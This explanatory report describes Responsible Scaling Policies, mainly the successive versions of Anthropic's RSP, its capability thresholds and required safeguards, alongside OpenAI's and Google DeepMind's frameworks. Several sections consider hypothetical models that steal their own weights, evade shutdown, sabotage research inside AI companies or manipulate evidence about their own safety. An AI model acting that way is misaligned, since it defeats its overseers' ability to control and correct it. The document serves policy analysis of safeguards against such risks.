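# How Responsible Scaling Policies tie testing and deployment decisions to what an AI model can do

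## What is a Responsible Scaling Policy, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI developer states in advance how much testing and protection its models will need as they become more capable, and when it will hold a model back. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023 and calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit that came up with the idea, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, which describe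 abilities that call for stronger protection, and eight had conditions for halting development.

These policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since borrowed from them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on such frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

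Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophes, and the company handles everyday harms such as bias and misinformation in its other work. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophes as events that a model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that do harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Why one fixed level of caution does not work

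Developers can predict fairly well that their next model will be better than the last, but they are much worse at predicting which particular skills it will have. Anthropic's chief executive began with this problem when he explained the policy to governments in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that the computation available for AI was growing eightfold a year and that general improvement followed from it predictably, but that nobody could say when a model would gain a specific ability, such as knowing how to construct a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster that nobody had designed.

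A developer in that position cannot sensibly apply the same level of caution to every model. If it assumes that every model could help someone commit mass murder, and so has experts attack each release and builds defenses against foreign spies, most of that effort goes to models that could not provide such help, and useful products are delayed with no gain in safety. A light check for every model may work well for years and then miss the one that is dangerous. An RSP is an attempt to match the level of caution to each model, using tests along the way to determine how much it needs.

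### METR's proposal

The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. The team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. Anthropic credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated September 26, 2023, set out the general idea a week after Anthropic's policy took effect.

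METR defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or scaling them up until those measures improve. Because the limit depends on current measures, a developer that improves its security or monitoring can safely handle a more capable model than it could before.

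METR wanted a good RSP to cover five things:

- Limits: what would the developer have to observe about a model's dangerous capabilities to conclude that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be?
- Protections: which of its present measures is the developer relying on to contain catastrophic risk?
- Evaluation: how will it catch the early warning signs in time?
- Response: if a model goes past the limits and better protections will take a while, is the developer prepared to pause, and to treat the dangerous model it already has with enough care?
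- Accountability: how can employees and outsiders check that the developer is keeping its promises, and what prevents it from changing the policy in a hurry or out of sight?

The parts of a policy are much less effective if any one is missing. A developer that sets a limit but has no test for it will not notice when a model passes it. A developer that tests carefully but hasn't decided what to do about a bad result will have to improvise, probably close to a launch date.

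METR was also clear that an RSP does not protect anyone by itself. The protection comes from information security, monitoring, research on making models behave as intended, and so on. What the policy adds is an obligation: the developer has to succeed at those things if it wants to keep scaling past a certain point. Amodei described the effect inside Anthropic, where the security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to step up hiring sharply to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time for the next tier of models. (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.)

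### One capability, two protections

METR's main example concerns biological weapons. In 2023, someone with enough expertise could probably already build one. The worry was that a language model might supply that expertise by walking a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work in detail. The wrong person could gain access to this capability by two routes, and METR asked for a protection on each.

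The obvious route is ordinary use, where somebody asks the model for help. The developer has to train the model to refuse, restrict what people may do with it and monitor what they do, so that no user inside or outside the company can get that help.

The other route is theft. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. A thief can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The first protection therefore depends on keeping the weights secure.

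In METR's example, the developer's response also depends on which protection is missing. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot secure the weights, withholding the model from the public is not enough, because a thief can steal an unreleased model too. In that case METR wanted the developer to secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. Security therefore has to be in place before the developer builds a model that might have the capability, while measures against misuse have to be ready by the time it deploys one. With both in place, METR saw no reason to stop, and the same knowledge of biology would probably bring large benefits to medical research.

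Anthropic's first policy made this distinction, separating deployment risks, which come from people actively using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Containment risks covered theft of the model and its escape on its own during internal use.

METR's second illustration covered that last possibility, a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that it could acquire money or computing power, copy itself and deal with unfamiliar obstacles. Strong security is again the main safeguard, partly because the model itself might try to steal its own weights. METR also considered models that could cause human extinction or automate AI research. Adequate protection against those might need advances in basic science whose timing nobody could predict, and METR suggested that an RSP might commit the developer to pause indefinitely until those advances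 arrived.

### If-then commitments and the terms they need

All of these examples are if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not. Amodei described each tier of Anthropic's policy this way. The form suits the problem because nobody has to forecast when X will arrive, so people who disagree strongly about the date can still agree on what should happen then. The developer does have to detect when a model has X, and most of the technical vocabulary of RSPs is about how to do that.

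A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified harmful thing, or some of the steps toward it. Testers might ask a model hard laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They might also run an uplift trial, which measures how much more novices achieve with the model than without it.

Such a test shows only what the testers manage to get out of the model, an effort called elicitation. In 2023 Anthropic listed several methods, including extra training, better prompts, access to tools and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model work through a task in stages. It classed a model by what it could do after up to 1% of the original training cost had been spent on such improvements. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year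 lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers draw many answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where they have the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result.

Tests also have to be frequent enough. Amodei wanted them at regular intervals as computation grows, so that Anthropic would not create a dangerous capability without knowing it. Raw computation is a poor measure for setting those intervals because algorithms also improve, so the same chips produce a better model a year later. Effective compute accounts for both computation and algorithmic improvement. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a year that brings three times the computation and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplies effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it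 by 9 × 9 = 81.

The "then" side of the commitment consists of safeguards against misuse, theft of the model, or harmful behavior by the model itself. These also have to cover internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not it is ever released, because an employee with bad intentions can misuse a model months before its release. Anthropic's first policy therefore applied its deployment measures to both internal and external use.

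### The comparison with biosafety levels

Anthropic arranged its commitments in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each higher level adds stricter precautions to the earlier ones. A chess program is at ASL-1 because it obviously poses no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but not enough to make a catastrophe likely. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk, and Anthropic thought the next generation might reach that level.

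A biosafety level is strictly a set of precautions, and Anthropic meant its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) mainly that way too, which makes the comparison closer than it looks. Anthropic also spoke of "ASL-3 models" for convenience, but it dropped that usage in October 2024, and since then an ASL has meant only a set of safeguards.

The comparison with biosafety levels fails at the top of the scale, because the highest AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. Scientists can study the specific pathogens that the highest biosafety levels cover, but nobody can say with much confidence which precautions would contain an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic admitted that its scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it", and wrote the policy in installments. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 at the outset and promised to define the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

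This was the least durable part of the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before reaching the one below it, saying that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. The 2026 versions use ASLs only to describe safeguards Anthropic already has. For future models, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

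### Why METR expected both sides to accept it

METR aimed the proposal at two groups that agreed on little. Some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium. Others thought it was too early to worry and that developers had to build more advanced systems before anyone could understand the dangers. Under a conditional rule, each group gives up little if its own view is right. Development halts if tests find dangerous capabilities, as the first group would expect, and continues if they don't, as the second would expect.

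As METR said explicitly, this works only if the tests are accurate enough. Someone who distrusts the tests has no reason to accept the deal, whatever they think of the danger. METR called the science of these evaluations very new, and was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Some readers had a different concern, that METR would seem to be offering RSPs in place of regulation, or conditional pauses in place of an immediate and possibly worldwide one. METR revised its text on October 26, 2023, to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, then or later. It also said that opinions about pausing varied within the group. A few days later, Amodei took a similar position on regulation and called RSPs a prototype for it. Companies would work out the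 practical details, and governments could turn the best of them into testing and auditing regimes.

METR also saw that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it allowed for an escape clause. A developer might in some circumstances continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

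### Versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The first three revisions adjusted the original structure, and the fourth, in February 2026, replaced much of it. Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4 as current on a page last updated on December 2, 2026.

- 1.0 (September 19, 2023): the original policy, with the ASL tiers and a commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind capabilities.
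- 2.0 (October 15, 2024): introduced capability thresholds with required safeguards for each, and limited the term ASL to safeguards.
- 2.1 (March 31, 2025): added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and split the one for AI research in two.
- 2.2 (May 14, 2025): took sophisticated insiders out of the scope of the ASL-3 security standard.
- 3.0 (February 24, 2026): a complete rewrite, which separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and introduced regular Risk Reports.
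- 3.1 (April 2, 2026): clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it.
- 3.2 (April 29, 2026): let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with oversight of the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
- 3.3 (May 26, 2026): revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- 3.4 (July 8, 2026): revised the automated-research threshold again and narrowed the group of employees who must receive fully unredacted Risk Reports.

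## Which capabilities count as thresholds, and what does each one trigger?

In all nine versions of its policy, Anthropic has worried that people might use a model to make weapons capable of mass killing, and that models might come to act, or do AI research, with little human direction. But the thresholds have changed a great deal, and so has what Anthropic promises to do when a model reaches one.

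### The ladder of 2023

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) assigned each model to an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined both how securely the company had to store the weights and what it had to do before anyone, including employees, used the model.

ASL-1 covered the chess program and also, for example, a language model from 2018. Such models needed no precautions.

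The example for ASL-2 was a system that can give information about biological weapons that a search engine can't find, but is wrong too often to be practically useful. Anthropic promised to protect ASL-2 models against opportunistic thieves, train them to refuse harmful requests, run a second model to catch harmful prompts and answers, and keep checking for signs of ASL-3.

A model could reach ASL-3 by either of two routes. The misuse route applied if access to the model would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded rival language models from this comparison to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

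A model could reach ASL-3 on autonomy grounds if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads to badly protected machines, and another was to plant a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached ASL-3 by passing at least half the tasks.

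ASL-3 was much harder to satisfy. Security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model's weights, and that even a state would have to spend heavily to steal them. Before release, world-class experts had to try to get the model to help them cause a catastrophe and fail. Anthropic expected this testing to take the experts many dozens of hours per subject. The company would also keep logs of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

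Anthropic had only sketched ASL-4, guessing that it would cover models that were the main source of national security risk in some field, such as cyberattack. It might also cover models that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown indefinitely without a focused human effort to stop them, or models whose stolen weights would massively boost a malicious AI development program. Storing such a model safely would probably take new security research and years of planning. Anthropic would also need positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine its safety measures.

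### Why Anthropic took the ladder apart

A single scale of safety levels causes problems because models aren't equally capable in every area. A model might program very well but know little virology. Under the 2023 rules, if that model passed the autonomy tasks, Anthropic would have had to apply every ASL-3 measure to it, including expert red-teaming on biological weapons.

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated capability thresholds, which determined when protections had to improve, from required safeguards, which determined what those protections had to be. It also divided each set of safeguards into a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft, so that a threshold could require one without the other. For example, the new threshold for AI research required at least ASL-3 security but no particular deployment standard, because a model that speeds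 up AI research is mainly dangerous if malicious actors obtain it or if it pursues goals of its own.

Anthropic dropped autonomous replication as a threshold in the same revision. It explained that it had originally chosen this ability to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the real threats were. It had since concluded that the ability, at the level it was testing for, did not justify ASL-3 protection. Anthropic had partly acknowledged this in the 2023 text, where it wrote that an ASL-3 model probably couldn't survive in the real world or get past even simple security measures.

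The remaining checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching a threshold required Anthropic to have protections in place, while reaching the checkpoint required it to start testing for the full AI-research threshold and publish an update. Anthropic also aimed to be at or close to ASL-3 security by then. If a model couldn't do the checkpoint tasks, Anthropic could conclude that it couldn't replace a researcher either, and rule out the AI-research threshold without running the harder tests.

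Withdrawing the trigger looks right on the merits, because an RSP is supposed to prevent a company from having to put expensive protections on a model that doesn't need them. But a company invites suspicion when it withdraws a trigger that its models are getting closer to, and Anthropic gave only its conclusion in the changelog, without the threat analysis behind it.

### The four thresholds of version 2.2

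Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
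| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state that already has expert teams | Probably ASL-4 deployment and security standards, still undefined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case that the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own is acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably a written case as well |

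The numbering is confusing, since AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and there is no AI R&D-3. The two weapons thresholds differ in who gets the help. CBRN-3 is about how many people could attempt an attack. Anthropic imagined attackers with money, up to a year to spend and no specialized knowledge, and asked how much further they would get with the model than with the online resources available in 2023. A model would reach CBRN-4, which is about how severe an attack could be, by enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

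To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its defenses would withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. It needed several layers of defense, realistic red-teaming, quick repair of any breach, and monitoring to check whether risk remained within the accepted range. Vetted users could get a less restricted version if other controls provided the same assurance.

The ASL-3 security standard covered theft by hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state programs that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It did not cover state hackers who target the company specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

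Since version 2.2, the standard has also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers it covers, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. These people are the best placed to steal a model, but Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards generally, than through theft. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic argued, the danger is sabotage by the model itself inside the company, which has little to do with theft. The CBRN-3 argument is weaker, since a single thief who publishes the weights also gives everyone an unguarded model.

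In 2023 Anthropic counted cyberattacks among the kinds of misuse that could put a model at ASL-3. From version 2.0 on, it instead placed cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to investigate, as the only entry. Anthropic could not yet say where a threshold should lie or what protections it should require, and it thought stronger protections might be unnecessary because the same skills help defenders. It left persuasion off the list because it considered the capability too poorly understood.

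### The four thresholds of version 3.4

Since February 2026, Anthropic has set out two responses to each threshold. The first is what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the second is what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It won't promise to carry out the second alone, arguing that a careful company that stops by itself may leave the lead to careless ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the two side by side.

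Under each recommendation for the industry, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that some disaster will not happen, or will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic describes what the argument will probably have to include but does not set a fixed list of controls.

The threshold for **non-novel chemical and biological weapons** is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold, but leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, including classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen users' requests and the model's answers. It recommends that every developer be able to argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously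 but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for **novel chemical and biological weapons** to fit the threat it had in mind more closely. Under the earlier wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording focuses on one bottleneck, the need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model now crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use it in place of that specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it. The harm only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which is a lower bar than before, but the required ability is defined more exactly and is probably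 higher.

At this threshold, Anthropic's plan for itself differs from its recommendation for the industry. It plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share ideas for early detection with policymakers. It recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-funded and well-staffed attackers, which would probably take security around "SL4". That is the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, and it should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 security for CBRN-4, the nearest equivalent, before it could go ahead. It now recommends protection against state-level thieves for the whole industry, including itself, but does not commit to providing it.

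The threshold for **misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings** depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do, so the same model could meet it in an AI laboratory but not in a customer's accounting department. A model reaches the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the threshold will apply first to models working inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

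Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. The recommendation is to make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the models are unable to do. Later it will need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether the models can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

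Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims include that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that countermeasures would probably be effective against catastrophic harm from milder forms. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, first that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than it believes. The claim about covert capabilities will weaken as models improve, so the argument will have to rely more on the other claims.

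The threshold for **automated research** covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now it tests only for AI research, because models are probably strongest in that field, testing is easier there, and rapid progress in it could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

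Anthropic's own plan at this threshold has five parts:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for signs of trouble from employees or from other AI systems;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave, using interpretability among other methods;
- internal red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty program together;
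- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

Some of this work began well before any model was near the threshold. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed the red-teaming goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with the bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

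The recommendation for the industry is far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue that its models will not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same must hold for malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. The developer also needs a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. AI systems may by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic wants that argument to deal thoroughly with the possibility that they have manipulated that evidence.

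According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. Anthropic therefore promises specific protections against a novice using a known pathogen, the danger it understands best, but mostly just effort on the danger it understands least. This is understandable, since no one can guarantee a defense that doesn't exist yet. But it reverses the 2023 approach, in which the promises grew stricter as the models grew more dangerous.

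### What counts as automated research

Anthropic has two alternative tests for this threshold, and meeting either is enough.

Anthropic's models would meet the replacement test if they could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. This is a much higher bar than AI R&D-4, which a model could reach by doing the job of one entry-level researcher. Two weeks before it dropped AI R&D-4, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached that threshold. AI R&D-4 also required a written case about misaligned models, and the threshold for high-stakes settings keeps roughly the same requirement.

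The acceleration test requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at double the normal rate, and that automated research or engineering plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Gains from more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity don't count toward that part. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

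"Double the rate of progress" means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so it would have to grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which need not double progress. For example, researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for computers to run their experiments.

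Version 2.2 used real estimates in an earlier form of this calculation. From 2018 to 2024, the computation that developers used for frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training contributed a factor of 3, which Anthropic estimated informally. Together, these factors give about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or a little over 1,200-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The figure of 81 is lower mainly because the newer example leaves out the gains made after training. Without them, the older estimates give 4.2 × 2.8, or roughly 12-fold growth a year, fairly close to the 9 in the newer example.

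Anthropic reworded the threshold twice within five months. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the amount researchers get done. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic chose the rate of improvement and introduced the two alternative tests. It also replaced the fixed historical period with a comparison to the progress it would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to AI research.

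Anthropic announced this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, although its changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because anyone can look up what happened between 2018 and 2024, at least roughly, but Anthropic has to estimate how much progress would have happened without AI.

Under the new comparison in version 3.1, AI could count as having doubled the rate of progress even if progress was no faster than before. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would have cut this to threefold, but AI assistance kept it at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Version 3.4 removed this consequence in July.

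In version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, that means 81-fold growth, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic set this requirement because it wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may well stay flat. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

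This reasoning holds if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But AI could be responsible for half of a company's progress without the company passing the acceleration test. If the chip shortage in the example then ended, progress could jump with no change in the models' abilities. The words "observe or expect" offer some protection, because a forecast is enough to pass the test. Anthropic relied on them in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

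### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI applies these tiers to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The tier determines when safeguards must be ready. A High model needs them before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. This resembles METR's original distinction between a model too dangerous to deploy and one too dangerous to have.

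OpenAI has since had to use the upper tier. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. OpenAI meant that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction.

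The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) at which a model could pose a severe risk if the developer took no extra measures. Three concern misuse, with one each for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Two more CCLs concern AI research, and a more tentative part of the framework deals with models that could reason their way around human control.

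For misuse CCLs, Google DeepMind recommends the second security level on RAND's scale. It recommends the third for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and the fourth for one that can automate it. Before releasing a model that has reached a CCL, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that its measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For the AI research CCLs, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. If the measures fall short, Google DeepMind may pause deployment or development, but the framework doesn't make a pause automatic. Google DeepMind also presents some of its measures as recommendations to the industry, because they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them. Anthropic reached a similar position in 2026.

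| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Under study, no tier | Part of the same CCL |
| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
| AI research | One threshold with two tests | High and Critical | Two CCLs |
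| Models that evade human control | One threshold | Under study, no tier | Exploratory levels |
| Manipulation or persuasion | None | None since April 2025 | One CCL |

The largest disagreement is about cyberattack. Astra's hacking ability put it in OpenAI's highest tier, which requires safeguards during development. The same ability alone would not put a Claude model over any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic could still decide to restrict such a model, and its hacking ability would matter to any argument about sabotage. But outsiders could not tell from Anthropic's RSP in advance what the company would do. The case for leaving cyberattack out was stronger in 2024, when it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more and no company had placed a model in a top tier for its hacking ability.

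The companies also set different thresholds for AI research. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical is that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts several months. Anthropic's acceleration test requires the pace only to double. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but on speed alone Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier. If the normal rate is ninefold growth a year, doubling the speed produces 81-fold growth in a year, and five times the speed produces about 59,000-fold growth. Google DeepMind's CCL for automation is closer to Anthropic's replacement test. It describes a model that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

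### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. It leaves out how many people would want to do harm with the model, how well the safeguards work and how much damage would follow, although those are what people care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts it with a risk threshold, which directly limits the probability and size of the harm. A risk threshold might, for example, limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

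A model can cross a capability threshold without exceeding a risk threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that society will accept a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, that 100 people a year would attempt one, and that a certain model's help raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 points. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of an attack rises by almost 10 points, nearly a hundred times the limit. If safeguards keep the help from 99 of the 100, it rises by 0.1 points, which is just within the limit. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold can only determine that safeguards are necessary, while the risk threshold also determines how good they have to be.

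Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled for this reason, but harder to apply reliably. Every number in the example is one that nobody knows. A developer can at least test whether a model gives correct instructions for a laboratory procedure, while the number of people who would use them to kill is largely guesswork. An optimistic company could reach almost any answer it liked by adjusting its guesses. The paper therefore recommends a division of labor. Companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where the capability thresholds belong, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for actual decisions. It regards regulators as the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it. (Legislators often use a cruder measure, the amount of computation that went into training, to decide which developers a law covers.)

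Anthropic's current policy includes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. It also includes a risk threshold without a number, the recommendation that catastrophic harm should not become "significantly more likely". Two honest developers could disagree about whether the same evidence showed they had met that recommendation, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

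## How much testing does a model get at each level of capability?

Testing whether a model is near a threshold can be expensive. An uplift trial needs human participants, and expert red-teaming needs specialists in subjects such as virology. Anthropic starts with cheap checks and runs the expensive tests only when a model is enough of an advance to need them.

### A model's route through version 2.2

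Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, describes this process step by step. A new model first gets a preliminary assessment, in which Anthropic tries to establish only whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in relevant areas, such as coding and science, have improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them.
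- Six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolding and similar techniques have accumulated.

In the first condition, effective compute is a measure of performance. A new model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the older one would have done with four times the training computation. Anthropic called the concept fairly new and said the company might replace it.

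The second condition exists because a model can become more capable after training. Its weights stay the same, but people find better prompts or build better software around it. Anthropic had no good way to convert such gains into effective compute, so it counted months instead. Because existing models can improve in this way, Anthropic could run the preliminary assessment on them as well as on new ones.

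If a model meets neither condition, Anthropic does no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides that the model needs it. A small, cheap model released soon after a large one would typically get no further testing.

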